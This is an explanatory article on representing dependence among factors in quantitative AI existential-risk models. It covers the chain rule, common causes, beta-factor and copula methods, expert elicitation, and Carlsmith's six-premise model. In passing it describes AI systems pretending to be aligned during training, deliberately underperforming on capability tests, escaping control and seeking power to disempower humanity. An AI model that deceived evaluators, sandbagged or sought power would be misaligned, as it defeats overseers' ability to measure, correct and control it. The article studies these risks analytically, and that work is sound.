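# Representing Dependence Among Factors in Quantitative Models of AI Existential Risk

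## How risk estimates are built from parts, and what dependence means

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential in some other way. Researchers often state this risk as a probability, informally called "P(doom)", and their estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Such estimates rest on judgement because there is no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. One common way to make that judgement more systematic is to split the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe into smaller questions, assign a probability to each, and combine the probabilities.

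### Why people split the question

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice of building risk estimates from parts to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to its causes. An event above an AND gate in the tree happens only if all the events below it happen, while an event above an OR gate happens if any one of them does. An event tree starts from an initial mishap and works forward, branching wherever a safety system may work or fail.

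Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, sketch an event tree for AI. It begins when a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can write highly convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor fails, but doing the same for AI systems in open-ended environments is much harder. Jackson and colleagues consider the classical method a poor fit without significant adaptation.

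Touzet and colleagues argue that putting numbers on each step lets decision-makers compare scenarios, shows at which step AI adds most to the danger, and gives analysts estimates to check against incident records and experiments. Carlsmith (2021) breaks one route to catastrophe into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and gives a more modest reason for using numbers. He argues that rough numbers communicate a best guess better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive. Two people who disagree widely about the conclusion may find that they agree on most of the steps.

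### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

Combining the parts requires some vocabulary, and a small invented example is enough to supply it. A forecaster considers two claims:

- A: developers build very advanced AI before anyone has a reliable way to control it.
- B: an AI system escapes human control for good.

The forecaster gives A a probability of 50%. If A is true, the forecaster gives B 40%; if A is false, only 10%.

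The 50% is a marginal probability, the probability of a claim before one assumes any other claim in the model true or false. The 40% is a conditional probability, the probability of B given that A is true, which statisticians write P(B given A) or P(B | A). The marginal probability of B is an average over the two cases: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, or 25%. The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination:

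| | B true | B false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| A false | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Total | 25% | 75% | 100% |

The marginal probabilities are at the edges of the table. Dividing a cell by its row total gives a conditional probability (20 / 50 = 40%).

Two claims are dependent when learning that one is true changes the probability of the other. Here, learning that A is true raises the probability of B from 25% to 40%. Learning that B is true also raises the probability of A, from 50% to 80%, because A and B are both true with probability 20%, which is 80% of B's 25%. Two claims can be dependent without either causing the other.

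### The chain rule

The probability that both claims are true follows from the chain rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, the top left cell of the table. The rule extends to any number of claims, as long as each new factor is conditional on all the earlier claims. For three claims, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The chain rule holds whether or not the claims are dependent. Multiplying the marginal probabilities instead gives 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5%, well below the true 20%. The two calculations agree only when P(B given A) equals P(B), which is the definition of independence.

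In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) multiply the probability of an AI-mediated catastrophe by the probability that such a catastrophe, if it happens, ends in some permanent loss. They note that this step needs no independence assumption. They also consider the chances that humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment after such a catastrophe, but they don't multiply these three together because the outcomes may overlap and share causes.

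The chain rule is appealing partly because it needs only six numbers to give the probability that six claims are all true, although the claims have 64 possible combinations of true and false. This calculation leaves out the other 63 combinations, and a catastrophe might happen in some of them. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore add a separate term for permanent losses that occur without the catastrophe they specify. Carlsmith accepts that an estimate from the premises alone is a lower bound.

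The rule also demands something difficult of the person supplying the numbers. To give P(C given A and B) one has to imagine a world in which A and B have already come true, and revise everything else accordingly. Carlsmith warns that people may not revise enough, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. On paper the calculation is then a correct use of the chain rule, while the numbers in it have slid back towards marginal ones. (Carlsmith adds that using very few premises has its own danger, since a single broad premise can hide several conditions that all have to hold.)

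Conditional probabilities can also conflict with one another. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a toy case in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a 30% chance of being feasible by some date and an 80% chance of arriving if feasible, which gives a 24% chance that it arrives. The essay then adds a 60% chance that people have a strong incentive to build AGI. If AGI is feasible, the chance of success is 90% with that incentive and 5% without it. The estimate falls to about 17%, and the essay attributes the drop to the first calculation's omission of incentives. But the new numbers imply a 56% chance of success given feasibility (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05), where the first calculation used 80%. Someone who had started with 56% would have reached 17% without mentioning incentives. Splitting a question into parts helps people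 notice when their beliefs are inconsistent, but it does not change their answer if those beliefs are already consistent.

### Conjunctive and disjunctive models

In a conjunctive model, a disaster happens only if every listed condition holds, while in a disjunctive model it happens if at least one does. As *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out, the disaster can be no more probable than the least probable condition in a conjunctive model, and no less probable than the most probable condition in a disjunctive one. The entry's examples are Carlsmith's six conditions, all of which must be true, and the AI researcher Nate Soares's account, in which any of several conditions can bring about the disaster. It treats both forms as simplifications. A real disaster might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone.

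Both kinds of description can fit the same event. Suppose that catastrophe needs both A and B from the example above. Equivalently, humanity survives if and only if at least one of two barriers holds: control methods arrive in time (A is false), or AI stays under human control anyway (B is false). In the table, the probability of survival is 30% + 5% + 45% = 80%, which is 100% minus the 20% for catastrophe. Carlsmith's appendix restates the argument this way, with premises about avoiding catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from a two-premise argument that AI will destroy humanity and turn it into a taxonomy of the ways humanity might survive.

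Restating a model of catastrophe as a model of survival does not account for dependence. Someone who gives the first barrier a 50% chance of failing and the second a 25% chance, and multiplies them as if they were independent, will make the same mistake as before and report survival at 87.5% instead of 80%. Nor does the rewording settle the factual disagreement between Carlsmith's kind of model and Soares's, which is about whether several failures have to coincide to doom humanity or one is enough. A conjunctive model of catastrophe is a disjunctive model of survival, but it is not a disjunctive model of catastrophe.

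### Events, parameters and answers

People who work on risk use the word "correlated" for at least three different things, and correcting for one does not correct for the others.

Dependence between events is a relationship between things that happen in the world. For example, if a safety team misses a dangerous behaviour before an AI system's release, it is more likely to miss the same behaviour afterwards. Such dependence often comes from a common cause, a factor that influences several parts of a risk model. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards may fail together because they share infrastructure, institutions, information or technical assumptions.

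A second invented example shows how much dependence can matter. Two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, so if their failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. Now suppose both rely on the same monitoring software, which is faulty 10% of the time. Each safeguard fails 55% of the time when the software is faulty and 5% of the time when it works, so each still fails 10% of the time overall. If the failures are otherwise independent, both fail together 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25% of the time, more than three times the figure under full independence.

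That last calculation multiplies the two failure rates within each case, which is valid if the software is the only link between the safeguards. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also accounts for a common cause before multiplying, in its case for cyberattacks. It treats every step of an attack as necessary and multiplies the steps' probabilities, but makes all of them depend on how well AI systems score on hacking benchmarks. A more capable system helps the attacker at several steps at once, and conditioning on the scores captures some of that link. How much it captures depends on how well the benchmarks measure the capability that the steps share.

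A common cause can also make one claim more likely and another less likely. For example, a frightening accident might raise the probability of strict regulation and lower the probability of hasty deployment.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about which probability to give a premise, expressed as a range or distribution of values. When two such probabilities are estimated from the same evidence, the estimates are likely to be wrong together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this dependence between uncertain parameters the state-of-knowledge correlation. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains it with two identical valves in a system that fails only if both fail to open. An analyst who has underestimated how often one valve fails has probably underestimated it for every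 valve of the same type.

The average estimate of the failure probability is 0.0015 per valve. Squaring it gives about 2.3 in a million for the pair. But the two valves share a single unknown failure probability, X, so the right quantity is the average of X², and that always exceeds the square of the average by the variance of X:

average of X² = (average of X)² + variance of X

With the example's data, the result is 6 in a million, about 2.7 times as high. In a simulation, the remedy is to draw one value for X on each run and use it for both valves.

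Drouin and colleagues caution against confusing state-of-knowledge correlation with common cause failure, and say that a risk model should include both. State-of-knowledge correlation also makes the two valve failures dependent in the informational sense, because learning that one valve had failed would raise the analyst's estimate for the other. The practical difference is that more data on these valves would shrink the state-of-knowledge correlation, but no amount of data would remove the dependence between two valves that share a power supply.

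Models of AI risk mostly leave out this second kind of dependence. Jackson and colleagues, who write chiefly about catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, say that most current models assume that parameters are independent, and that this assumption is "rarely justified". They also indicate that it persists because the number of pairs to think about grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten. Carlsmith tried sampling from ranges for the premises, but noted that this missed certain correlations. Outside AI, a Sandia National Laboratories report by Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues reviews ways to include dependence in a probabilistic risk assessment, even when the analyst has little information about it.

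Correlation between survey answers is a fact about the respondents. For example, people who say that future AIs will be mere tools also tend to say that people can always switch them off. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs formed two such clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Some of the pattern may come from the mix of respondents. On a five-point scale of agreement with "catastrophic risks from AI are overstated", safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied.

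Even a very strong correlation between respondents' answers would not show that the events are dependent. Suppose two respondents both consider a pair of claims independent, but one is pessimistic and gives each claim 90%, while the other is optimistic and gives each 10%. Their answers will be perfectly correlated. Conversely, if every respondent thinks the claims are strongly dependent but they all give the same marginal probabilities, those probabilities will show no correlation.

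### Cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk. For the forecaster in the first example, whether A is true is a crux for B, because the answer would change their estimate of B from 25% to either 40% or 10%. If A and B were independent, the answer would not change that estimate, so every crux involves dependence between the question and the outcome.

People can disagree about a topic without it being a crux. Field looked for cruxes by asking where experts agree and diverge, which is a sensible place to start, but two experts can differ sharply over a statement that neither would treat as a reason to revise their estimate of the risk. To find out whether a statement is a crux, one has to ask each expert for the probability they would give the risk if the statement were true and if it were false.

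Cruxes can also depend on one another. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes one prompt instructing a language model to state each crux as two contradictory premises about objective facts, and another requesting a forecasting question broken into "independent (or semi-independent)" components. If components are independent, one can estimate their probabilities separately and multiply them, but independent components are hard to find in AI risk. For instance, the speed of AI progress plausibly affects both whether small accidents give warning of larger ones and whether governments have time to respond, so the answer to either question is partial evidence about the other. Someone who counts both answers at full weight has counted the speed of progress twice. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* illustrates this with an anecdote about Abraham Lincoln, who asked a messenger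 for names to learn whether two matching reports came from separate investigations or were the same story arriving by two routes. Some researchers, including the members of the MTAIR project (Modeling Transformative AI Risks), have responded by mapping the cruxes, with an arrow wherever information about one question bears on another.

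## The mathematics: how far independence can move an estimate

If a modeller leaves out a common cause and treats the parts of a model as independent, the estimate can be badly wrong even when every marginal probability is right. Two invented examples show how large the error can be.

### Two examples with a hidden cause

Suppose any one of five routes is enough for a good outcome with advanced AI, and a forecaster gives each route a 30% chance of working. If the routes are independent, all five fail with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the chance that at least one works is 83%.

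Now suppose the forecaster does not know how hard it is to make AI safe. In an "easy" world each route has a 55% chance of working, and in a "hard" world only 5%. The two worlds are equally likely, so each route still has a 30% chance overall. If the routes are independent within each world, the chance that at least one works is:

- in the easy world, 1 − 0.45⁵ = 98%
- in the hard world, 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

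The average is about 60%. The forecaster has not changed the estimate for any single route, but the chance that all five fail has risen from 17% to 40%.

The second example is a conjunctive model. Catastrophe requires six premises, each with a 50% chance of being true. Independence gives 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Suppose instead that each premise has an 80% chance in a dangerous world and a 20% chance in a safe one, and that the two worlds are equally likely. Then all six hold with probability

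½ × 0.8⁶ + ½ × 0.2⁶ = 13%

which is about eight times the first figure.

The hidden cause bunches successes together without changing their average number, which lowers the estimate in the first example and raises it in the second. In the first example, an average of 1.5 of the five routes work with or without the hidden cause. With it, an average of 2.75 routes work in the easy world, where only one is needed, and 0.25 work in the hard world, where usually none do. Bunching therefore makes it less likely that at least one route works. In the second example, catastrophe requires all six premises, so a world in which only three come true contributes nothing to the estimate. Bunching makes it more likely that all six come true together.

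The average of a power is at least as large as the power of the average. With two parts, such as the two valves that share an unknown failure rate, the difference is the variance of that rate. The ratio of the first quantity to the second grows as parts are added. The rule applies to the chance that all six premises hold. It also applies to the chance that all five routes fail, and raising that chance lowers the chance that at least one works.

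The size of the effect depends on how different the two worlds are. In the table below, the marginal probabilities stay at 30% for each route and 50% for each premise, and only the gap between the worlds changes.

| Gap between the two worlds (percentage points) | Five routes: at least one works | Six premises: all hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 83% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 80% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 69% | 5.9% |
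| 50 | 60% | 8.9% |
| 60 | 49% | 13% |
| 80 | not possible | 27% |
| 100 | not possible | 50% |

A small gap has little effect on the first estimate, while a gap of 40 points more than triples the second. The dependence behind these figures is moderate. In the two original examples, the correlation is 0.30 between any two routes and 0.36 between any two premises, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means the two always come true or fail together.

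The chain rule gives the right answer without any mention of hidden worlds, as long as the forecaster conditions each premise on the earlier ones. Each premise that comes true is evidence that the world is the dangerous one, so the correct conditional probabilities for the six premises are 50%, 68%, 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%. Their product is 13%.

### The limits when nothing is known about dependence

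Someone who knows only the marginal probabilities can still say how high or low the combined figure could be. Two of the limits are already familiar: the largest single probability is the minimum for a disjunctive model, and the smallest is the maximum for a conjunctive one. Two more complete the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

- The chance that at least one claim is true is no higher than the sum of the probabilities (or 100%, if the sum is larger).
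- The chance that all the claims are true is no lower than the sum of the probabilities minus (n − 1), where n is the number of claims, or 0% if that is negative.

The probability that at least one of the five routes works can range from 30% to 100%. Out of 100 equally likely worlds, each route works in 30. If all five work in the same 30 worlds, the probability is 30%, the same as for a single route. If they overlap as little as possible, four routes are enough to cover all 100 worlds. The probability that all six premises are true can range from 0% to 50%. It is 50% if they are all true in the same 50 worlds, and 0% if the second is true only where the first is false.

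These ranges are too wide to be much use as forecasts, but they narrow if the only dependence comes from a common cause that pushes every part the same way. The independent figure then becomes one of the limits, so the first range shrinks to between 30% and 83%, and the second to between 1.6% and 50%. Under that assumption, the independent figures of 83% and 1.6% are the most optimistic ones consistent with the marginal probabilities, so neither is a central estimate.

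### When dependence runs the other way

Some causes push two parts of a model in opposite directions. Touzet and colleagues mention that advances in AI could enable more sophisticated cyberattacks and also improve defences against them. Suppose an attack succeeds only if attackers have strong tools and defences are inadequate, each of which has a 50% chance. These chances are 80% and 20% if AI progress is fast, and 20% and 80% if it is slow. Both conditions then hold with probability 16% in either case, while independence would give 25%. The chance that at least one holds is 84% instead of 75%.

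Negative dependence can also arise when people respond to a failure. Suppose two serious AI accidents each have a 20% chance of happening. If the first happens, developers and governments react, and the chance of the second falls to 5%. For the second to keep its overall chance of 20%, its chance must be 23.75% when the first does not happen. Both accidents then occur with probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 1%, compared with 4% under independence. The chance of at least one accident rises slightly, from 36% to 39%.

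That last rise comes from holding the second accident at 20% overall, which helps isolate the effect of dependence but may not describe a real response. If the second accident has a 20% chance without a reaction to the first and a 5% chance with one, its overall chance falls to 17%. Both accidents still occur 1% of the time. The chance of at least one is 36%, the same as if nobody reacted, because a response that begins only after the first accident cannot prevent it.

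Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models are snapshots that set a likely attack against an assumed defence, and so leave out how defenders adapt and attackers change tactics. Adaptation can increase risk. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing campaign in which the attackers learn from their first hundred failures, so a model with a constant success rate understates the chance of an eventual breach.

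*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which concerns insurance for AI agents, describes a milder effect. It counts rapid patching as a protection, because hidden faults have less time to accumulate when companies rebuild much of their software every few months. Rapid patching weakens a shared cause of failure, but it does not make one failure reduce the chance of the next. A model of AI risk may contain all of these effects at once, and then it is not obvious whether assuming independence makes the final estimate too high or too low.

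### Shared failures and the beta-factor model

Engineers often deal with common causes by using the beta-factor model, which the nuclear industry adopted in the 1970s. It assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures, called beta, comes from events that disable every similar component at once. The remaining failures are independent. For a system with several layers of protection, the calculation has three steps:

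1. Multiply a layer's failure probability by beta. This is the chance of a shared failure that disables all the layers.
2. Multiply the failure probability by (1 − beta), and raise the result to the power of the number of layers. This is the chance that all the layers fail separately.
3. Add the two. (This is a slight approximation, which matters little when failures are rare.)

If four layers each fail 20% of the time and are independent, all four fail together 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time. If instead a tenth of each layer's failures are shared by all four, shared failures defeat every layer 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the time. The remaining failures, which are independent, coincide across all four layers another 0.18⁴ ≈ 0.1% of the time. The total is about 2.1%, or 13 times the independent figure.

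Under independence, a fifth layer would cut the risk by 80%, from 0.16% to 0.03%. In the beta-factor calculation, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from shared failures, so a fifth layer would cut it only from 2.1% to 2.0%, while halving the proportion of shared failures would cut it to 1.1%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that two risk models might give different estimates of a risk but the same answer about which measures reduce it most. These two models differ on both.

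The same problem affects defence in depth, the use of several imperfect safety techniques to protect against dangerous AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. Under the beta-factor model, if just 1% of failures are common to all ten techniques, the risk is about 0.1%, ten million times the figure for independent failures.

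Dung and Mai then examine how much failure conditions overlap in practice by comparing seven techniques for aligning AI systems against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training methods: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and training a strong model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. All three are vulnerable to five of the same conditions, including very rapid growth in capabilities and AI systems that pretend to be aligned during training. AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts, look more promising as a pair because they share only one weakness. Both might fail if a system generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways.

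This comparison helps show where common causes may lie, but it cannot supply a value for beta. Dung and Mai reached their verdicts by argument, call their analysis exploratory, and do not estimate how likely each condition is or how often a technique fails under that condition. Some of the verdicts are also unsettled. In iterated amplification, for example, people break a task into easier parts for weaker AI systems. Dung and Mai's table rules out deceptive alignment as a weakness of this technique, but their discussion suggests that it may be one.

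The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every layer, but many causes would disable some layers and spare others, as the debate example suggests. A shared cause can also affect more than the safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the institutions and infrastructure that prevent a catastrophe may also be the ones people need to recover from it.

### Copulas

The beta-factor model works for components that either fail or don't. Many quantities in a risk model, such as the cost of an attack or the date of a breakthrough, can take a whole range of values. A copula is a function that joins the separate distributions of such quantities into one joint distribution, without changing any of them. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, sets out the result that makes this possible, known as Sklar's theorem. For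 any joint distribution F of quantities X₁ to Xₙ, there is a copula C such that

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

where F₁ to Fₙ are the separate distributions. An analyst can therefore choose the distributions first and the dependence afterwards.

The most familiar version is the Gaussian copula. In a simulation, it works as follows:

1. On each run, draw one score for every factor from a bell curve, with the chosen correlation between the scores.
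2. Convert each score into a percentile.
3. Give each factor the value at that percentile of its own distribution.

For a yes-or-no claim with a 30% probability, the third step counts the claim as true when its percentile falls in the top 30%.

For the six premises at 50% each, a correlation of 0.5 between the scores gives a joint probability of exactly one in seven, or about 14%, close to the 13% from the two hidden worlds. Giving each premise its own random number and subtracting a single shared one, which represents the common cause, produces scores with that correlation. All six scores are then positive only if the shared number is the smallest of the seven, and each of the seven is equally likely to be the smallest.

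The Gaussian copula has a well-known weakness in modeling joint extremes. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) defines tail dependence as the chance that one quantity exceeds a high percentile given that another exceeds the same percentile, in the limit as the percentile approaches 100. Under a Gaussian copula, this limit is zero for any correlation short of perfect, so the most extreme values of two factors behave almost as if they were independent, even if the factors move together strongly in ordinary conditions.

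The t-copula is an alternative that starts with the same correlated scores but, on each run, divides them all by one shared random number. When that number is close to zero, every factor takes an extreme value at once. The table compares the two methods for a pair of factors with a correlation of 0.5, using a t-copula with four degrees of freedom (the setting that controls how often joint extremes occur).

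| If the first factor is in its worst … | chance that the second is too, if independent | Gaussian copula | t-copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of outcomes | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 1% of outcomes | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% of outcomes | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

In the Gaussian column the chance keeps falling towards zero, while in the last column it levels off at about 25%. At the 0.1% level the two copulas differ by a factor of five, although the correlation is the same. But for the six premises at 50%, both give exactly one in seven, because dividing the scores by a positive number does not change which of them are above zero. The choice of copula matters most for rare events, which are usually the subject of a catastrophe model.

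*NatPar* (2026) demonstrates the problem using frost insurance across several regions. Insurers rely on good years in some regions to offset bad years in others. The paper kept the correlation between regions at 0.3 and increased only the tail dependence, which was enough to expose the insurer to the most extreme losses again.

Observations of ordinary conditions may not reveal which copula is right. *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (2026) examines cases in which a copula describes the dependence correctly until the largest values occur. It shows that an analyst looking for the worst possible tail risk, given the separate distributions, needs to search only these cases. Years of data on small AI incidents could therefore fit a Gaussian copula well and still provide little evidence about whether the largest failures would coincide.

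### What AI risk modellers recommend

Papers on AI risk modelling from 2025 and 2026 broadly agree that analysts should represent dependence. Touzet and colleagues criticise published estimates for tending to overlook it, and recommend methods that can include it, mainly Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table giving each variable's probabilities for every combination of its direct parents. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also recommends these networks and describes them as underexplored in AI risk management. Touzet and colleagues suggest copulas when an analyst expects factors to move together but cannot say what causes what. They warn that validating a network's arrows and choosing the right copula are both hard.

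*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to put this into practice. When one factor, such as an attacker's skill, affects several steps of a cyberattack, the paper adds it to the network as a common parent of those steps. When an attacker has several alternative paths, the paper combines them with the formula for independent events but handles shared steps separately. Suppose two paths begin with the same step, which works half the time, and each then needs a different second step, which works 60% of the time. Each path succeeds 30% of the time. Treating the paths as independent gives a 51% chance that at least one succeeds, but the correct figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4²) = 42%.

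Murray and colleagues considered copulas but decided against them for simplicity. They also left out some dependence, such as the likelihood that more people will attempt an attack if it has a better chance of succeeding.

They identify one common cause of error in their estimates, which start from tests of what AI systems can do. If the tests understate those abilities, perhaps because a system deliberately performs badly, every estimate built on them will be too low. They expect that the probability of this, if a model included it, would outweigh every other parameter. Adding more scenarios would not help, since the new ones would rest on the same tests.

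None of this work estimates dependence from records of AI failures. The cybersecurity models that apply this method rely on expert judgement for the effect of AI. Perrier illustrates copulas and related tools with a simulated delivery business and proposes borrowing "lookalike" distributions from similar technologies because data on AI are scarce. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which models the costs of selling AI-based software, describes the mathematics of shared shocks as mature and the calibration as the open problem. There have been too few AI catastrophes to fit a value for tail dependence, so analysts have to use data from events such as cloud outages and faulty software updates. These events show how failures spread through shared infrastructure, but it is much less clear that they can help estimate whether, for example, governments and AI developers would fail at the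 same time.

Jackson and colleagues are more cautious about adding dependence to a model. They do not defend independence, since they expect an AI system that is good at writing malware to be good at evading detection too. But each correlation is another number for someone to guess, and the uncertainty in those guesses could cancel out the benefit. They see this as a reason to build models with fewer parameters. They would also compare several models and trust an estimate more when models with different assumptions agree on it. That is reasonable only if the assumptions really differ, because models that all treat their parts as independent could agree closely and share the same error.

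The agreement among these papers should be discounted similarly, because they share authors. Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos co-wrote the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, the methodology, and the review by Touzet and colleagues. Perrier also co-wrote the review.

### Asking experts about correlation

Without data, people have to estimate the numbers. The simplest approach is to ask them for a correlation directly, but this has several problems, one of which is that "a correlation of 0.5" is ambiguous. In the copula example, the scores behind the premises had a correlation of 0.5, but the premises themselves, as true-or-false claims, had a correlation of 0.33.

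Some of the correlations an expert might give are also impossible. If one claim has a 10% chance of being true and another 50%, the probability that both are true is at most 10%, so their correlation cannot exceed 0.33. With three or more factors, the correlations constrain one another. An expert who gives a correlation of 0.9 between A and B, and 0.9 between B and C, has implied a correlation of at least 0.62 between A and C, perhaps without realising it.

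Conditional probabilities are easier to think about. For two uncertain quantities, an interviewer can ask: "If the first turned out to be above your median estimate, what is the chance that the second would be above yours?" An answer of 50% means no correlation. Under a Gaussian copula, the answer converts to a correlation ρ through the formula

answer = ½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

so an answer of two-thirds means a correlation of 0.5. For yes-or-no premises, the interviewer can ask for the probability of the second given that the first is true, and again given that it is false. The two answers should average out to the expert's marginal probability for the second premise, which is a quick check for consistency.

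Murray and colleagues partly follow this approach, since their experts estimate each step of an attack assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. They also keep the same experts for a whole model, because estimating one parameter often helps with the next. Even without questions about correlation, one model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

Asking about every pair of premises adds 15 questions for six premises and still doesn't determine the probability that all of them are true. For example, suppose A and B are independent claims with a 50% chance each, and C is true exactly when A and B are both true or both false. Every pair is independent, yet all three are true 25% of the time instead of the 12.5% that full independence would give. If C is instead true exactly when A and B differ, every pair is still independent, but all three are never true together.

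An interviewer can avoid some of this by asking about the common cause itself, as in the examples of the easy and hard worlds. The expert names the background condition that would most change the other answers, gives its probability, and then estimates the probability of each premise with and without it. For six premises, that takes 13 numbers, compared with 21 for the six marginal probabilities and 15 correlations. The 13 numbers determine the probability of every combination of premises, provided nothing else links the premises once the condition is settled. This assumption is the method's main weakness. If the expert names the difficulty of alignment, for example, the speed of AI progress may still connect several of the premises, and the estimate would then still be partly wrong.

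## Multiplying premises: Carlsmith's model and its reviewers

Carlsmith's model of AI risk multiplies six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true. By the chain rule, their product is the probability that all six premises are true, so the model doesn't need separate correlations. It is unclear whether people assume the earlier premises are true when they choose their numbers.

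### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith worries that problems with their objectives would lead some of them to seek power in ways nobody intended.

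| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
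| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published these figures in April 2021 and described them as unstable. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. Using low or high values for every premise gave estimates from 0.1% to 40%.

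In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without publishing new probabilities for the premises. His old probabilities for premises three to six multiply to 9.9%, so the total would have stayed just below 10% even if he had become certain of the first two. Either he had raised his probabilities for some of the later premises, or he was giving weight to scenarios that the premises leave out.

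Carlsmith's numbers reflect some dependence between incentives and alignment difficulty. In an appendix, he restates the argument with three premises and no separate step for incentives, and gives alignment difficulty 35% instead of 40%. He lowers it because, without strong incentives, a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. Given his 80% probability of strong incentives, the two figures imply a 15% probability for alignment difficulty if incentives are weak (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%).

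Someone who forgot to assume the second premise, and so used 35% in the six-premise version, would get 4.5% instead of 5.1%. Several such errors together can have a larger effect. If Carlsmith's probabilities for premises three, four and five were each ten percentage points too low, the corrected product would be 9.3%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a group of errors people make when they multiply probabilities across a list of stages. His example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver described six stages that Trump had to get through, and six probabilities of about 52% multiply to 2%.

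*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky suggests that Silver probably estimated the later stages using his existing view of Trump. If Trump had won the early contests, he would have been a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, so the later stages should have had higher probabilities. One upset cannot show that 2% was wrong, and Yudkowsky admits that it was too late to register his disagreement in advance. But the mechanism he describes is real, and its effect can be large. In the earlier example of six premises at 50% each, a hidden common cause raised the joint probability from 1.6% to 13%, and a forecaster who failed to condition each premise on the earlier ones would have missed all of that increase.

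Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and two others: people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, and a catastrophe could happen even if one premise is false. He replies that a possible bias in one method does not make another method better, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. The three problems have different remedies, and not all of them bias the estimate downwards.

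#### Failing to update on earlier steps

The fifth premise shows how hard conditioning can be. To estimate its probability, a forecaster has to assume that misaligned AI has already caused more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people to the problem, before damage reaches that scale. If the fourth premise comes true, people have probably seen such warnings and responded badly, which is a reason to expect them to respond badly again.

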